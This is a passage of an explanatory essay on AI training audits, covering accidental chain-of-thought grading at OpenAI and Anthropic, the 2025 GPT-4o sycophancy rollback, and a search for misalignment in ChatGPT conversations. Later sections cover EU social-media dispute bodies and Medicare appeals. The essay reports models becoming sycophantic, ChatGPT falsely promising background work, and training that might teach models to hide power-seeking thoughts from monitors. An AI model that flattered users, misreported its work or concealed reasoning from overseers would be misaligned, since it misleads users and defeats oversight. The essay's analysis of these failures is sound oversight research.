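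OpenAI therefore aims to avoid putting strong training pressure on chains of thought. The Decoder reported that the company reaffirmed this commitment in March 2026, the month it released GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### The scan of past training runs

OpenAI also built a system that automatically detects training on chains of thought, and ran it on past training runs. The scan found that graders in some of those runs had been able to read the chains of thought of the models they were scoring, according to *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* by Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. The quoted title is from OpenAI's own post on the incident.

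OpenAI published the post on May 7, 2026. A news summary, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, lists the affected models as GPT-5.4 Thinking, the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, and the mini models from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was unaffected. If those ranges include every version, the total is seven, which fits the "at least seven" reported by the newsletter Ninzaverse.

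For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (complete attempts at a task). Redwood could not tell whether the 1.5% referred to all of the reinforcement learning or only one part of it, and assumed the former.

Users could not have complained about this, because a chat doesn't show what a grader read during training. The approvals had also gone through without anyone at OpenAI noticing, so the question was reopened only after a search of the training process.

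### The tests for damage

OpenAI first checked whether the graders had used the chain of thought by comparing the scores of a grader that could read it with those of a grader that could not. The two agreed about as often as two graders without access that had slightly different instructions, so any effect was too small to distinguish from the effect of rewording the grader's prompt.

OpenAI then checked the models for changes using its monitorability score, which measures how well an observer can identify properties of a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. The score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected. The rerun seems to have been only an experiment, and the company did not rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

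In further experiments, OpenAI trained models with pressure on their chains of thought to see how much pressure would change the reasoning. Various amounts of training did not change the properties OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. All but one of these experiments applied the pressure to more samples than the accident had affected in any released model.

These results make a large, general effect unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence against an effect on rare statements. In a hypothetical example from Redwood Research, GPT-5.4 Thinking mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the score only in those. That is 15 trajectories in every million (Redwood's post says 150, apparently a slip). The model might learn to leave out such remarks without otherwise changing its reasoning. The graders' scores would still agree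 almost perfectly, and the monitorability score wouldn't change.

The comparison of graders could also miss a small effect everywhere. If rewording the prompt changes 3% of scores, a further 1% caused by the chain of thought could easily go unnoticed. A frontier training run is so large that 1% of 1.5% of it may still be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would mean 1.5 billion were affected. That could be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly monitorability degrades. OpenAI knows the real size of the run but treats it as commercially sensitive.

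### What the outside reviewers made of it

Before publishing, OpenAI showed a draft to Redwood and to two organisations that test AI models for dangerous behaviour, Apollo Research and METR. Those two do not appear to have published their conclusions, so Redwood's review is the only detailed outside judgment.

Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused about deploying the affected models. The reviewer saw perhaps a 3% chance that the training had taught the models to hide troubling thoughts, such as a desire for power. Even then, the chain of thought would probably still reveal an attempt to do something damaging. But OpenAI would have lost evidence that the model had bad aims, and later models trained on its outputs might pick up the same aims.

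The main dispute was over how much readers must take on trust. OpenAI's staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking scenario unlikely but could not share the reason. Redwood found the post very reasonable for readers who assume that the missing facts favour OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" for those who suspect the company of reporting selectively. Most readers are probably somewhere in between, and they can't easily settle on either view without more data from OpenAI.

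The review improved the record because Redwood complained in its first version that crucial facts were missing, and OpenAI added answers to the most important questions before publication. An outside reader who saw only the finished post could not have prompted those additions.

Redwood also doubted that the accident was the biggest threat to the models' chains of thought. OpenAI trains some models partly on text written by earlier ones, and this could pass on uninformative reasoning. Rewarding a model for how its final answers look can also change how it reasons, even if no grader reads the reasoning. A detector that looks for graders with access to chains of thought would miss both problems.

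OpenAI fixed the faulty reward systems and expanded the detector. According to Ninzaverse, the detector now alerts the researcher responsible in private, then posts the case to a channel that the whole company can read. That should catch a repeat of this mistake during training, when it is still easy to fix. OpenAI also reopened the approvals, found no clear sign of harm, and let them stand without changing the models. That was probably reasonable given Redwood's estimates.

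### Anthropic made the same mistake more than once

A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed a larger exposure in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of training episodes, a technical error gave the software that assigned rewards access to chains of thought. These episodes involved operating a computer through its screen, office tasks and a small set of science and engineering problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

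Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* set this beside two earlier incidents. The table adds OpenAI's.

| Model | Share exposed | Apparent cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 | Not given | Unclear priorities about avoiding it |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 0.01%, near the end of training | Technical error |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% | A different technical error, also in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |
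| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Grader had access by accident |

Anthropic said it did not know whether the error had significantly affected how Mythos Preview reasons. In one relevant test, it had replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase. The model solved as many problems as before, so it was not hiding useful information in its choice of words. But a model that leaves something out of its reasoning would also pass that test. Anthropic's safety case for the model relied little on chains of thought, which the company does not consider a reliable way to detect harmful intent, so the error mattered less to Anthropic than to OpenAI.

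Redwood argued that a simple audit would have found the problem sooner. If somebody had read the exact input to the reward system in 100 random cases, about eight would have shown the error. The number would have been one or two for GPT-5.4 Thinking and almost certainly none for the smaller Opus 4.6 incident. Redwood also suggested an automated test that could cover far more cases by changing only the chain of thought and checking whether the reward changes. It estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken someone a few hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process to prevent it would have taken a couple of weeks, though it admitted that it was speculating about Anthropic's internal workings.

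In the same article, published shortly before OpenAI's disclosure, Redwood Research praised the company for "seemingly succeeding" in keeping such pressure off its models' chains of thought. Redwood based its praise on how openly the models described their bad intentions and on what it had heard about OpenAI's efforts. Neither source of evidence could reveal a faulty grader, which is a good reason to discount assurances from anyone who has not seen the training records.

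### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The problem with the GPT-4o update was much easier to spot. OpenAI began releasing the update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. People soon found that ChatGPT had become sycophantic. It praised them too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company approved the update. Automated tests of skills and behaviour generally looked good, and users who got the new model in a small trial seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model before launch, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly mentioned sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional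 reliance.

OpenAI therefore had to choose between good measurements and a vague unease. People made the final decision, but they deferred to the measurements, which did not cover everything they needed to.

The user trial shared part of that blind spot with the training because both used people's ratings of ChatGPT's answers. The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Its user trials also measured thumbs-up ratings, among other things. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in a trial that counts the same ratings. The trial couldn't show whether a model that users liked was also good for them.

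By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem clearly from its monitoring and user feedback. That night it reduced the worst of the behaviour by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

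OpenAI's later account gave more detail about the approval process. Problems with deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is testers' judgment and the user trial looks good. OpenAI also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

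The testers look wiser in hindsight than they may have at the time. OpenAI doesn't report how often they felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. If that happened often, the new rule will hold back some good updates as well as bad ones. That still seems worthwhile for a product used by 500 million people a week, as ChatGPT was then, when a delay lasts only a few days.

### Looking for trouble in how users respond

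People noticed the GPT-4o update because it changed so much at once. Rarer failures may never produce enough complaints for anyone to see a pattern. In January 2026 OpenAI described a way to search for them, set out by Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*:

1. AI judges read past ChatGPT conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models.
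2. They look for conversations in which the user's mood gets worse.
3. For each one, they consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, quoting evidence from the conversation.
4. They group the problems they find, so that staff can look for patterns.

Users don't have to file a complaint, or even realise that ChatGPT made a mistake. One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, but the request didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup, and the user lost all their data. A reviewer reading only the request and the code might well have approved the answer, because the mistake became obvious only when the user came back upset. In another case, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times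 while the user waited for hours.

Sheahan found that conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour. That makes them a good place to start looking, but most violations may lie elsewhere. If a share *d* of all conversations turn sour, and these are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they hold

2*d* / (1 + *d*)

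of the conversations with violations. If a tenth of conversations turn sour (an invented figure), that is about 18%. The judges would need to read a random sample of the others to learn about the remaining 82%.

This search is most likely to miss flattery. Someone who is told that a bad business plan is brilliant has no reason to get upset until the plan fails, which may be long after the conversation ends. Sheahan's method might have caught the April 2025 update where it fuelled someone's anger or distress, but probably not where it only pleased people. An appeal system has the same problem, because sellers who are satisfied with a wrong decision have no reason to appeal it.

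The judges seem reasonably capable. On a test set labeled by human experts, newer models found more problems, raised fewer false alarms and judged severity better. GPT-5 did better than o3, which did better than o1, a model only about a year old at the time. The judges also detected differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users had already pointed out, such as GPT-5's cooler tone. This helps confirm that the method works, but the individual examples, such as the Excel macro, are better evidence that it finds problems nobody knew about.

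Sheahan describes the findings as a guide for safety research and for improving the rules. The method has no step for going back to the user whose spreadsheet was deleted.

### What a retrospective audit needs

OpenAI could scan its past training runs only because it still had records of what the graders had read. It could undo the GPT-4o update in a day because it had kept the previous version ready to run. Its record of conversations is less complete, because Sheahan's judges can read only those that users have agreed to share, and people who opt out may run into different problems.

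An audit also needs a check that was missing when the decision was made. Repeating the original tests on the GPT-4o update would have produced another approval. Even a new test can miss the problem if it measures the wrong thing. In 2026 OpenAI added full monitorability results to its published reports on four older models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those results were very unlikely to expose the grading error, because the error had not visibly changed the score. OpenAI found the error by examining how it had trained the model.

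In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI researchers expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. They found that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase a model's control over what it writes. They call measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. If they are right about the trend, audits that rely on written reasoning will be less informative for later models than for today's.

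Outside reviewers need access to the evidence and freedom to publish their conclusions. When METR (2026) evaluated a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, it could read the model's raw chains of thought. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. A company has legitimate secrets to protect, and METR disclosed the arrangement, but readers can't tell what the report would have contained without these restrictions. None of these reviewers could order OpenAI to do anything.

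The last requirement is a remedy that still works. Restoring the old GPT-4o stopped the flattery, though it did nothing for anyone who had already acted on bad advice. The grading error can't be fixed this way, because there is no unaffected version of GPT-5.4 Thinking to restore, and making one would mean repeating the affected training. Stopping a model before release avoids much of this problem. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. The company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Once a model is in use, delay weakens the remedy, because OpenAI may have trained newer models on its outputs by then, and withdrawing the old model would not change the newer ones.

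## Social media in the EU: appeal to an outside body

Under the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which came fully into force in February 2024, someone who disagrees with a social media platform's decision about a post can take the dispute to an independent body. The platform has to cooperate with that body but doesn't have to obey it. Similarly, the outside organisations that reviewed OpenAI's models could publish an opinion but could not make the company act on it.

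### The route of one removed post

In 2025 a Czech photographer who takes artistic nudes challenged Facebook's removal of a photo. Both nipples were blurred, in line with the rules of Meta, Facebook's owner. The Act gives people in this position several ways to object:

1. The platform, whose first decision is often automated, sends the user a statement of reasons (Article 17), which has to explain the options below.
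2. The user can complain to the platform itself for at least six months after the decision. Article 20 forbids the platform to decide these complaints solely by automated means.
3. The user can take the dispute to a certified dispute body (Article 21). National regulators certify these bodies for independence and expertise, and the user chooses among them. The decision does not bind the platform.
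4. The user can go to court, whatever the platform or the dispute body decided.

In December, the photographer appealed to Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body based in Dublin. According to the centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), its reviewers disagreed with the removal and recommended restoring the photo for adults only. Meta restored it in March 2026.

Article 20 guarantees less human judgment than it may seem to, because a platform could probably satisfy it by having an employee approve an AI's recommendation. The coding-agent studies show how little attention people pay after approving many of these. The European Parliament's *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (2026), a written question to the European Commission, asked how the Commission checks that platforms follow the rule.

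### Few disputes leave the platform

Platforms reported making more than nine billion moderation decisions in the first half of 2025, most on their own initiative, according to InfoCom's *Δύο χρόνια Πράξη για τις Ψηφιακές Υπηρεσίες* (2026). Users contest only a small fraction. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions inside the platforms since the Act began to apply. The platforms reversed 30% of these, or almost 50 million.

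The Commission's count for outside bodies covers a shorter period and fewer platforms. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. If internal appeals arrived at a steady rate, there were about 41 million in those six months, or roughly 23,000 for every outside dispute. The ratio is very rough, but outside review was clearly rare. Neither the 30% nor the 52% measures how often platforms are wrong, because users choose which decisions to contest.

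Many users don't know they can appeal to an outside body. The ODS Network's *Best Practices for a functioning, user-friendly and sustainable ODS Sector* (2026), a joint paper by certified dispute bodies, describes a platform that mentions these bodies only behind a link labelled "Information for people in the EU". But use is growing. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

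### Winning by default

Between April 2025 and March 2026, the Centre received more than 24,000 disputes. About 12,400 were eligible, meaning they fell within its scope and came with enough information to process. By the end of March it had made 10,285 decisions, but its reviewers had seen the disputed content in only 2,907 of those cases.

In the other 7,378, the platform had not supplied the content. The Centre asks for it and, if nothing arrives within 30 days, may make a *default decision* in the user's favour. It makes this ruling on procedural grounds, without judging whether the user broke the rules.

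| Dispute about | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Default decisions | Overturned after seeing the content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Suspended accounts | over 5,000 | under 150 | about 5,000 | 35% |
| Removed posts | about 2,000 | nearly 600 | about 1,200 | 52% |
| Posts left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | about 1,100 | 63% |
| All disputes | 12,400 | 2,907 | 7,378 | 59% |

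(The number of default decisions on suspended accounts is an estimate by subtraction. The last row also includes a few disputes about pages and groups.)

Users won 88% of all decisions but only 59% of those where reviewers saw the content. The lower figure is a much better guide to how often reviewers agreed with the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) gives an overturn rate of more than three-quarters for the Centre's first ten months, but nearly two-thirds of users' wins in that period were defaults, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025).

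Even the 59% depends on which cases the platforms documented. If they mostly supplied content when they expected to win, reviewers would have overturned more than 59% of the full set. The figure might be about right if the platforms instead lost track of old or complicated cases at random.

### The platform holds the evidence

The system works worst for account suspensions. Users have sent the Centre more than 14,000 requests to review a suspended account since it began accepting them in mid-2025, and more than 5,000 were within its scope. It has been able to review fewer than 150. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of the more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram accounts.

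The rows of the table probably differ because the Centre cannot always see the disputed content without the platform's help. A post that a platform has left up is usually still online, so the Centre can follow the user's link to it. A removed post is visible only to the platform, unless the user kept a copy. A suspended user may also have lost access to the account and everything in it. Suspended users, who have the most at stake, are therefore the least likely to get a real review.

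According to the Centre, platforms sometimes say they can't find the content, or send something of little use, such as the short biography on the user's profile. They also justify not supplying content by arguing that many suspensions punish behaviour, whereas Articles 20 and 21 cover decisions about information that users provide.

The ODS Network accepts this argument for conduct such as phishing, spreading malware, or running several accounts to inflate engagement figures. It rejects the argument when a platform suspends someone for repeatedly posting forbidden material, because each strike against the account began with a decision about a particular post. That seems right to me, because otherwise a platform could remove ten posts, each removal open to challenge, and then block any challenge to the resulting suspension by calling the posts a pattern of behaviour.

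YouTube supplied no original content during the period of the Centre's first report, and the Centre decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes. YouTube "strongly" disputed the findings, according to AFP's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* (2025). A spokesperson told Courthouse News that the Centre lacked the necessary privacy safeguards, and that YouTube would not share user data without an agreement that complied with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The spokesperson added that creators could still use YouTube's own appeals system.

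The privacy concern has some merit, since a disputed video or comment thread can contain personal data about people who have nothing to do with the dispute. The dispute bodies reply that the DSA and the GDPR already provide a legal basis for sharing, and that a platform can't require a separate agreement before it cooperates. An agreement did help in practice, since YouTube has now signed one with the Centre and sent its first content. YouTube still maintains that comments under videos fall outside the DSA's dispute system.

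If a platform doesn't take part and the outside body decides for the user by default, the platform has to pay a fee, but it can still choose whether to restore the suspended account. The platform therefore has less reason to take part than a defendant in court, where the winner can enforce a default judgment.

### Compliance is voluntary

Lawmakers deliberately left the dispute bodies' decisions non-binding. Experts and policymakers feared that binding decisions would in effect privatise the courts, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026). Platforms must still "engage in good faith", but they and the dispute bodies disagree about what that requires after a decision.

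The best figures on compliance come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, an article by Eder, Russo and colleagues from User Rights and the moderation-software company Tremau, reports that platforms handled the content as User Rights recommended in 64.9% of cases. The rate was close to 90% for TikTok and about 13% for Meta's platforms. These figures include cases where User Rights agreed with the platform, so the platform had nothing to change. Complainants got what they asked for in 69% of cases against TikTok, 53% against LinkedIn and less than 7% against Meta.

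User Rights has an interest in showing that its work matters, but that would not explain why TikTok's rate is so much higher than Meta's. The mix of cases may account for some of the gap, but is unlikely to account for most of it. The likelier explanation is that the two companies have different policies about complying.

Much of the benefit of an outside body comes before any ruling, when it gets a willing platform to look at a case again and fix its error. When User Rights opens a case, it sends the user's explanation to the platform and invites it to reconsider. Platforms corrected their decisions at this stage in 35.8% of its completed cases, with more than half at one platform and around 2% at another.

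Appeals Centre Europe has less complete data, and says it still doesn't receive consistent information about what platforms do with its rulings. Its chief executive, Thomas Hughes, said in Gazeta Prawna's *Przybywa skarg na działania platform, pozasądowy organ ma pomóc* that platforms had carried out about half of its decisions to restore or remove content in 2025. That figure probably leaves out most default decisions. According to Hughes, X responded to contact from the Centre by suing it in Ireland for defamation and for misleading users about its powers. He expects to defeat the claims.

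The ODS Network wants regulators to confirm that platforms must answer every decision and give specific reasons when they refuse to comply. It also wants a presumption that platforms will comply unless they have a stronger reason than disagreement, such as a clear error in the decision or a conflict with another legal duty. This presumption would make decisions almost binding, and platforms could fairly object that lawmakers had considered binding decisions and rejected them. The duty to answer is easier to defend because it leaves the choice with the platform while letting users and regulators see what the platform chose.

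Some decisions come too late to help. The Centre's decisions took 65 days on average. The ODS Network describes a user who posted about a candidate on November 25, before an election on December 1. The platform removed the post on November 26 and restored it on December 3, then refused to take part in the dispute because the restriction had expired. A ruling could no longer have restored the post before the election, but it could still have established whether the removal was justified and whether any strike should stay on the account.

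### Challenging a decision to leave a post up

The DSA also allows appeals against approvals. If a platform leaves up a post that someone reported, that person can complain to the platform and then go to a dispute body, just as the author of a removed post can.

Disputes over decisions to leave content up made up 39% of the Centre's eligible cases, compared with 16% for disputes from users who wanted their own posts back. Disputes over content left up also succeeded more often. The Centre overturned 63% of the decisions it could review in these cases.

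The results varied widely by subject. The Centre overturned 70% of decisions to leave up posts that users had reported as hate speech (1,006 of 1,433), and 36 of 45 decisions about suspected scams. But it agreed with the platforms on 69% of reported misinformation, and on all 19 posts reported for selling restricted goods. These results are some evidence that the Centre, at least, doesn't simply side with whoever complains. Dispute bodies may have a financial incentive to favour users, because users choose the body and platforms pay it for each case.

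Three organisations, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,160 reviewed disputes about posts left up. The Centre overturned the platform in 68% of their cases and in just under 60% of the others. The organisations know the rules and choose clear violations, so their results are weak evidence about reported posts in general. However, groups that monitor hate speech do uncover wrong approvals, because they search persistently and anyone can see a public post.

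The Centre knows of only a handful of cases won by the three organisations in which the platform carried out the decision. In the rest, the platform rejected the decision or never answered, and most of the offending posts are still online. In March 2026 another group submitted hundreds of disputes about racist comments on Instagram around a Champions League match. The Centre overturned Meta's decision in all 20 disputes it had reviewed by the time of its report, but several of the comments stayed up.

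The right to appeal also depends on getting an answer to the original report. Slovak monitoring in *digiQ's 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* (INACH) found that platforms removed over 85% of the illegal content reported through special channels for expert organisations. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess ordinary users' reports. TikTok took a median of half an hour but left up nearly 80% of the reported content. HateAid (2025), a German group that supports victims of online abuse, found that missing reference numbers and incomplete replies made it nearly impossible for people to follow up.

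If a platform never replies to a report, there may be no decision to appeal. The dispute bodies want regulators to treat prolonged silence as a decision to leave the post up. Without such a rule, a platform could avoid outside review by ignoring reports, and so benefit from doing less than the law requires. This route is also unavailable if nobody reports the post.

### Who should pay

The platforms' broader complaint is about fees. Sullivan and colleagues run or work with the Digital Trust and Safety Partnership, an industry group that represents platforms in talks with the dispute bodies. They point out that all eleven certified bodies are free for users, while the platform pays whether it wins or loses. In their view, this rewards the bodies for handling many cases rather than handling them well.

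In 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested outside dispute resolution in a laboratory game that imitated content moderation. Dispute resolution made the platforms' decisions more accurate, but under two conditions that the final EU law dropped. The outcome bound the platform, and complainants paid a fee large enough to matter, which they got back only if they won.

In Shavell's sorting mechanism, the cost of appealing deters people who expect to lose. The DSA lets dispute bodies charge users a nominal fee, but users choose which body to use, so a body that charges will lose cases to those that don't. Hungary's dispute body charged about 10 euros until new rules abolished the fee in March 2026.

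So far the lack of a fee seems to have caused limited harm. Outside disputes are still rare compared with internal appeals, and the ODS Network reports no worrying pattern of abuse. But about half of the disputes that reach the Centre are ineligible, and User Rights declared 4,281 of its 8,749 cases inadmissible, many because they fell outside Article 21. A small refundable fee might discourage some of these. All the bodies would have to charge the same fee, because they compete with each other, and a fee would make little sense while most suspended users can win only a default decision that the platform ignores.

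### Correcting the system as well as the post

When a platform restores a wrongly removed photo, the software that removed it may keep removing similar ones. The Centre rules on individual disputes and does not add general observations about policy, so the platform would have to work out for itself what went wrong, and a successful appeal does not require it to do so.

Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms look for trends in the rulings and use them to clarify policies, retrain moderators and adjust the thresholds at which automated systems act. They argue that this would save platforms money, since better moderation means fewer disputes and lower fees. So few disputes go to outside bodies that I doubt the savings alone would persuade a big platform.

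Pressure from regulators may matter more. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require the largest platforms to assess and reduce the systemic risks their services create, and Article 35 lists carrying out dispute bodies' decisions as one way to reduce them. *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* (Hughes, 2026) describes the rulings as a source of data for this work. In April the Centre gave its case studies from the three organisations to the EU's board of national regulators. Most of the disputes in the Slovak study concerned hate speech in Slovak that the platforms' automated filters had missed or that nobody had assessed, and the Centre overturned the platform's decision in 84% of those it reviewed. If the filters are weak in Slovak, improving them would deal with far more posts than individual appeals could.

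Adjusting a threshold is risky. If a filter removes posts that score above a certain level for hatefulness, lowering that level catches more hateful posts but also removes more innocent ones. The Centre found both kinds of error in its cases, overturning 70% of the decisions to leave up reported hate speech and 45% (35 of 77) of the decisions to remove posts as hate speech. A platform that reacted only to the first figure, which comes from far more cases, would probably increase wrongful removals. It would do better to use the disputes to find the languages and types of post that its filter gets wrong, and then measure how common those errors are in a random sample of its own decisions.

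All of this depends on platforms and dispute bodies giving each other better information. The dispute bodies and the platforms' industry group are negotiating a standard list of what a platform should send for each type of case, and reference numbers that would let both sides find the same decision. An outside study for the European Commission, announced on November 13, 2026 in the Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, concludes that the system is operational but needs clearer law, more consistent procedures and good-faith cooperation. It examines the disputes over eligibility, evidence, fees, compliance and informing users, and recommends measures for each. The Commission discussed Article 21 with the largest platforms at a workshop in October. It says it will use the study in its supervision, but the study does not represent its position on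 whether any of those platforms has broken the law.

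## Health insurers: denials, appeals and automatic outside review

When a private Medicare plan refuses to cover a treatment and upholds the refusal on appeal, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without the patient having to ask. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, and more than half of its members are in private plans. In the EU, social media users who lose an appeal within a platform have to take the dispute to an outside body themselves, and very few do.

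This section covers refusals of *prior authorisation*, an insurer's approval before treatment. A doctor sends the insurer a request with the patient's records, and the insurer decides whether the treatment is medically necessary and covered. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that 99% of people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run form of Medicare, need prior authorisation for some services, mostly expensive ones such as chemotherapy and hospital stays.

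AI can compare the records with the coverage rules, then approve the request or recommend a denial. In 2025 insurers took a median of about one day to answer a standard request, and KFF thinks AI and electronic request systems are probably part of the reason.

### The appeal ladder in Medicare Advantage

The first three stages of an appeal are:

1. The patient or doctor asks the plan to reconsider.
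2. If the plan upholds its denial, it has to send the case to an independent review entity. The patient doesn't need to ask.
3. A patient who loses there can seek a hearing before an administrative law judge, if enough money is at stake.

After one request, outside review no longer depends on the patient's persistence, which matters because many of these patients are seriously ill and in no position to start a second dispute after losing the first.

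The rule may also change how plans handle the first stage. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) compares Medicare Advantage with two kinds of insurance that have no automatic outside review: Medicaid managed care, for people on low incomes, and the federal insurance marketplace. In 2025 the overturn rate was 67% in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid and 43% in the marketplace. The health department's inspector general has suggested that plans may check a denial more closely when they know an outsider will see it next. This is a plausible explanation for the difference, but the comparison supports it only weakly because the three groups differ in age, health and treatments. Plans also have a direct reason to avoid losing before the independent reviewer, because a loss lowers their star rating, Medicare's published quality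 score.

### Appeals in 2024

Medicare Advantage insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and denied 4.1 million of them (7.7%) in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 of the denials (11.5%), and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 380,000 of those (80.7%). Appeals therefore reversed about 9% of all denials at least partly.

The other 90,000 or so appeals should have gone on to the independent reviewer. That is only about 2% of denials but almost one in five appeals. On social media in the EU, by contrast, there was roughly one outside dispute for every 23,000 internal appeals. Automatic forwarding seems very good at moving cases from the first appeal to the second, but it can't affect the 3.6 million denials that nobody appealed.

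Like other overturn rates, the 80.7% does not measure how many denials were wrong. KFF points out that some first requests may have lacked the right documents. In those cases the denial was reasonable given what the plan had, and the appeal succeeded because it supplied new evidence. Shavell's model assumes that people who lose can tell whether the decision was wrong, but patients often have to rely on a busy doctor to tell them that and to write the appeal.

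Denial rates are also a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Elevance 4.2%. But Elevance received 3.0 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so each company issued about 13 denials for every 100 members. An insurer that requires approval for many routine treatments will approve most of them, which makes its denial rate look low.

### Why the 2025 figures look so different

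Since March 2026, insurers have had to publish their own figures for the previous year. KFF collected them from the largest companies and found that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests in 2025, and that 67% of appeals succeeded. Insurers may have become stricter and less willing to admit mistakes since 2024, but comparing these figures with those for 2024 can't establish that.

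The 2024 figures come from counts that insurers report to the government. The 2025 figures cover six companies with 69% of members. They are percentages from insurers' websites, mostly without the counts behind them, so KFF had to weight them by membership instead of by the number of requests. Two insurers of equal size, one with UnitedHealth's 2024 figures and one with Elevance's, would together deny 6.4% of the requests they receive, but the average weighted by membership would be 8.5%, about a third higher.

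The appeal figures differ in scope too. The 2025 overturn rate excludes urgent requests, and under federal guidance it should cover all levels of appeal, including outside review. The 2024 rate covers only reconsideration by the plan. Insurers also had some freedom in 2025 to choose which cases to count, but a proposed federal rule would remove that freedom.

### Nursing facilities: 95% of appeals succeed

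Rates for individual treatments differ widely from the overall rates. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises two 2026 inspector general reports on care after a hospital stay. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

| Requested stay | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that ended in approval | Denials reversed |
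| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-term care hospital | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Skilled nursing facility | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |

Almost every appeal of a nursing facility denial succeeded, yet patients left 82% of those denials unchallenged. KFF suggests that plans may routinely deny care they should approve, or that they may expect few appeals and find it cheaper to give in to each one than to let the independent reviewer hear it. In the second case, a reversal would be weak evidence that the denial was wrong.

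The second explanation is incomplete, because plans face the same outside review over long-term care hospitals, where most appeals failed. Cost might account for the difference. Traditional, government-run Medicare paid an average of $43,000 for a stay in a long-term care hospital in 2023 and $16,000 for one in a nursing facility, so plans have more reason to defend the hospital denials. But I suspect that many of the nursing-facility denials were also hard to defend. Either way, patients who appealed did far better than those who accepted the denial. Even patients who won had to wait, because an initial denial delayed these kinds of care by five to six days on average.

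The independent reviewer could examine a random sample of unappealed denials to estimate how many were wrong. Reviewing a few hundred a year would cost little compared with reviewing 90,000 forwarded appeals.

### No figures for AI alone

None of these numbers is broken down by whether AI was involved in the decision. A bill in Congress, the Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act, would require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved or denied with the help of AI.

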